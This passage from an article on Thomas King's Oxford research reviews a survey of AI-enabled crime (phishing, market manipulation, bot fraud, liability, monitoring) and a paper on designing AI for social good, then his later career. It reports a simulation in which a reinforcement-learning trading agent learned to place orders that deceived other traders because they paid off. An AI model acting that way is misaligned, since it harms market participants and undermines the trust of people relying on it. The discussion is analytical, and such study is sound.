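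They then kept only crimes that were plausible with existing AI, depended on it and broke domestic law, which excluded war crimes.

| Area of crime | Feared use of AI | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Trading programs that deceive other traders, pricing programs that keep prices high, bots that promote worthless shares | Simulations and economic theory, plus a real case in which bots spread false news about a company whose shares rose from under $0.10 to above $20 |
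| Drugs | Smuggling by drone or unmanned submarine, bots that sell drugs | US authorities had seized remote-controlled submarines used for cocaine |
| Offences against the person | Harassment by bots or fake videos, torture by interrogation machines | Microsoft's chatbot Tay had learned from users to send abuse to a feminist activist; the concern about torture came from a single legal article |
| Sexual offences | Chatbots and sex robots that make users more willing to offend | Disputed |
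| Theft and fraud | Bots that collect personal data, personalised phishing, cloned voices | Experiments on social media users |

The survey shows what academics were worried about in 2017, which may not match what criminals were doing. Homicide and terrorism are missing because the literature hardly discussed them, and King and colleagues say both need attention.

### Two experiments

The paper opens with two experiments as evidence that AI-crime is possible. One concerns phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks people into giving away personal details. Phishing works about four times as often when the message is tailored to its target, but tailoring takes time. In 2016 the researchers Seymour and Tully used machine learning to tailor messages automatically to people's past behaviour and public profiles, and persuaded social media users to click on links. The experiment showed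 that a program could personalise deception with little effort, but it didn't measure how many people would go on to fill in a form or how much money a criminal could make.

In the other experiment, Martínez-Miranda and two colleagues built a program that traded in a simulated market and learned by reinforcement, trying out actions and repeating those that made money. While exploring, it placed orders that misled the other traders. These orders were profitable, so it kept placing them. The result shows that a program told only to make a profit can learn to manipulate. But a simulated market has no regulator and no human traders who might notice the deception, and King and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had studied this kind of manipulation outside simulations.

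They also describe how pricing programs might fix prices without an agreement. Suppose two shops sell the same kettle for £30. If one shop cuts its price to £28, it normally wins customers from the other. But if the other shop's program matches the cut at once, both shops sell about as many kettles as before and earn less on each. Two programs that can predict this will leave the price at £30. Matching a rival's price is legal and often a sign of healthy competition, so a regulator would struggle to say what either shop had done wrong.

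### When an agent does what nobody planned

King and colleagues identify four threats that apply across the areas of crime. They call the one in the simulated market *emergence*, meaning that agents, alone or together, behave in ways their designers did not expect.

A government can respond by limiting how much freedom agents have. Germany, for example, allowed tests of self-driving cars in special zones as long as the cars stayed below a certain level of autonomy. Developers could also add a "compliance layer", which takes legal rules written in a formal language and, before the agent acts, removes any plan that would break them. Here the paper draws directly on research about norms for agents, citing two papers on norm compliance that Birna van Riemsdijk, one of King's doctoral supervisors, wrote with others, and a 2013 volume on normative multi-agent systems by van der Torre, one of his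 examiners, and others.

A compliance layer is a form of regimentation, which King had argued against in his thesis. The Oxford paper adds an objection from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt that people can contest a law in court, but not code that stops them from acting.

A criminal could also leave the compliance layer out. The paper therefore suggests that regulators run new trading programs in a simulated market before allowing them into a real one. Markets are too chaotic for a simulation to predict what a program will do, but it might reveal a danger nobody had thought of. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because regulators can test only the programs that owners submit.

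### Who is guilty?

A second concern is *liability*. A serious crime usually requires both a guilty act and a guilty mind, and AI can separate them. A person may intend the crime while a machine carries it out, or a machine may do something that nobody intended or foresaw. King and colleagues discuss four ways to assign guilt:

- **Direct liability** holds the agent itself responsible. But an AI system has no legal personality and can't defend itself in court, and blaming it could let the people behind it escape.
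- **Perpetration by another** treats the agent as a tool and blames whoever meant to use it for the crime.
- **Command responsibility** blames a superior, for example in the army or police, who knew or should have known about the crime and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.
- **Natural probable consequence** blames a developer or user who was reckless or negligent, if the harm was a likely result of what they did.

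The trading program is a hard case for all four. Its owner meant no deception, so perpetration by another doesn't apply. Negligence might, especially now that a published experiment has made the danger easier to foresee. However, according to the paper, market manipulation requires an intention to deceive. If neither the owner nor the program had one, the program may have caused harm that isn't yet a crime.

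Legislators could drop the requirement of fault and punish everyone who contributed to the outcome. Floridi had proposed sharing responsibility in this way for harms that arise from many individually neutral acts. The paper also quotes Williams, who disagrees. He argues that the criminal law is entitled to condemn people because of their guilty mind, and that difficulty in proving a guilty mind is no reason to abandon the requirement. For a grave offence, a compromise could produce a sentence too light for the victim and too harsh for a programmer who did nothing obviously wrong.

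In *Asking “Whodunnit?” in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post about the findings, Floridi (2019) concludes that legal responsibility must stay with the humans who design, develop and use the technology, but he leaves open how to divide it among them. He also lists the danger that sex robots could desensitise people to sexual offences, but omits the paper's caveat that the robots might increase such offences, reduce them or make no difference.

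### Detection and persuasion

The third threat is that AI-crime may be hard to *monitor*. A smuggler on a submarine can be arrested and questioned, but an unmanned submarine may contain nothing that leads back to its owner. Bots are also cheaper to release than to find. Social media companies can train software to detect bots, but only on ones they already know about, so it may miss more advanced ones.

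Some schemes also cross from one system to another. Bots might praise a share on a social media site, and trading programs that read the site might then buy it. Neither the site nor the stock exchange sees the whole scheme. In a remedy the paper takes from van Lier, the site passes relevant posts to the exchange, which judges whether they are part of a fraud and reports back so that the site can act. Companies would have to share information about their users, which raises the sort of privacy question that King had modelled at Delft.

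The other proposals for monitoring are more modest:

- Investigators could look for warning signs specific to a crime, such as a company with no audit committee.
- They could use simulations to learn what a crime looks like, although it is often hard to link several online accounts to one person.
- Manufacturers could leave traces in their products, as Adobe did by putting a watermark in synthetic speech. A criminal can avoid the watermark by using someone else's software.

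The last threat is *psychological*. People may trust a bot enough to be manipulated by it, and King and colleagues found no proposed remedy for this. They found conflicting remedies for the more speculative danger that human-like machines encourage people to commit crimes. Some writers want to ban human features in machines, such as a gender, while others want to keep these features and program the machines to object to abuse.

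### How the forecast has aged

The warning about fake videos has held up well. King and colleagues noted that many of the early ones were pornographic and that people could use them to harass victims. According to May 2025 news on the Oxford Internet Institute's profile page *William Hawkins*, an Oxford study found an "explosion" of easily available AI models intended for making sexualised images of women without their consent. The finding concerns the supply of tools, not the number of women harmed. King and colleagues gave this danger one paragraph, under harassment, and devoted most of their section on sexual offences to robots and chatbots.

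King and his colleagues doubted that a bot could manipulate one person over a long period, because bots were poor at conversation. They expected criminals to use bots to find likely victims and then have a human take over, with some help from software. Language models have since removed most of the limits on bots' conversation, so King and his colleagues underestimated this kind of fraud.

A 2018 report on malicious AI by 26 experts, which the University of Cambridge presented as a warning about criminals, terrorists and rogue states, called AI one of the best hopes for defence against automated hacking. King and his colleagues also disagreed with this report, arguing that relying on AI too much could backfire. They gave the example of corporate fraud, where executives who know how the detection software works can change their methods to avoid it. This is a good reason not to rely on AI alone,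 but it doesn't show that AI is a poor defence against hacking. Their own paper describes a 2016 contest in which seven AI systems found and repaired their own weaknesses while attacking one another's.

King (2019) made one small check on real criminals, reported in a footnote to the journal version. A search for "Artificial Intelligence" on three dark-web markets found nothing, though according to the footnote such services might exist under another name or on more specialised markets.

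### Designing AI for social good

King's other main Oxford paper, *How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020), defines beneficial uses of AI as those that reduce problems affecting human life or the natural world, or that bring about socially preferable or environmentally sustainable developments. King and his colleagues searched the literature between October 2018 and May 2019, analysed 27 projects, and identified seven factors that designers should consider.

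| Factor | Advice to designers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability and incremental deployment | Test essential requirements step by step, starting in the lab | Anti-poaching software planned patrols as if the ground were flat, until field tests showed the mistake |
| Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors | Stop people from gaming the inputs | Teachers judged by how many pupils a program rates as at risk could inflate maths grades |
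| Receiver-contextualised intervention | Fit interruptions to the user, who may ignore them | A program for people with cognitive disabilities repeats a declined reminder later |
| Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes | Explain decisions in familiar terms and say what the system is for | Staff at homeless shelters found it counter-intuitive when a program explained its choices with a map of friendships |
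| Privacy protection and data subject consent | Respect the level of consent that applies to the data | Researchers tracked hand hygiene in hospitals with depth images that hide people's identities |
| Situational fairness | Remove irrelevant personal traits but keep relevant ones | A virtual teaching assistant congratulated men who were expecting a baby and ignored women |
| Human-friendly semanticisation | Leave people free to decide what things mean | A program may predict how courts will interpret "violation", but it should not define the word |

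The paper states its clearest position on AI safety in the first factor. Nobody can test a system in every situation it will meet, so testing can't prove that it is safe. But developers can state a safety requirement precisely enough for a test to show when the system fails it. They should begin testing in a protected setting, move to wider ones only if the system still meets the requirement, and be ready to stop at any point. Floridi and colleagues accept mathematical proofs and simulations as part of this process, but point out that both depend on assumptions that may be false in the real world.

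The factors can conflict. For example, explaining how a system reaches its decisions may help people to game it. The paper tells designers to balance the factors in each case, and to leave one out only if they have a clear and morally defensible reason. This is sensible but hard to test, because a designer who ignores a factor can always offer a reason. The evidence is also weaker than the number of projects suggests. The authors chose seven of the 27 as especially representative, partly for their potential to support the factors, so these seven are mainly illustrations and only a weak test.

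Other researchers have used the list. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (2021) adopts the seven factors as norms for value sensitive design, a method for building human values into technology. It argues that AI designers need such additional norms because AI systems can be opaque and behave unexpectedly.

### Back to engineering

King later returned to software engineering, which he had done at UBS before finishing his first degree. According to TransitionZero, he held senior engineering posts in AI, psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits and abilities) and banking, and founded an educational platform for structured debate. TransitionZero doesn't name the platform. The degrees it lists for him, from Delft and King's College London, match the CV in his thesis, so this is the same Thomas King.

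In 2026 he was a senior software engineer at TransitionZero, a non-profit founded in 2021 that makes software to speed up the building of clean energy, according to its job advertisements. King worked on the backend, the part of a program that users don't see. His specialities included event-driven systems, whose parts react to messages as they arrive, and the tools engineers use to test software and monitor it while it runs. He had also researched message-driven software at Lancaster, although the parts of a company's own system don't usually have competing owners.
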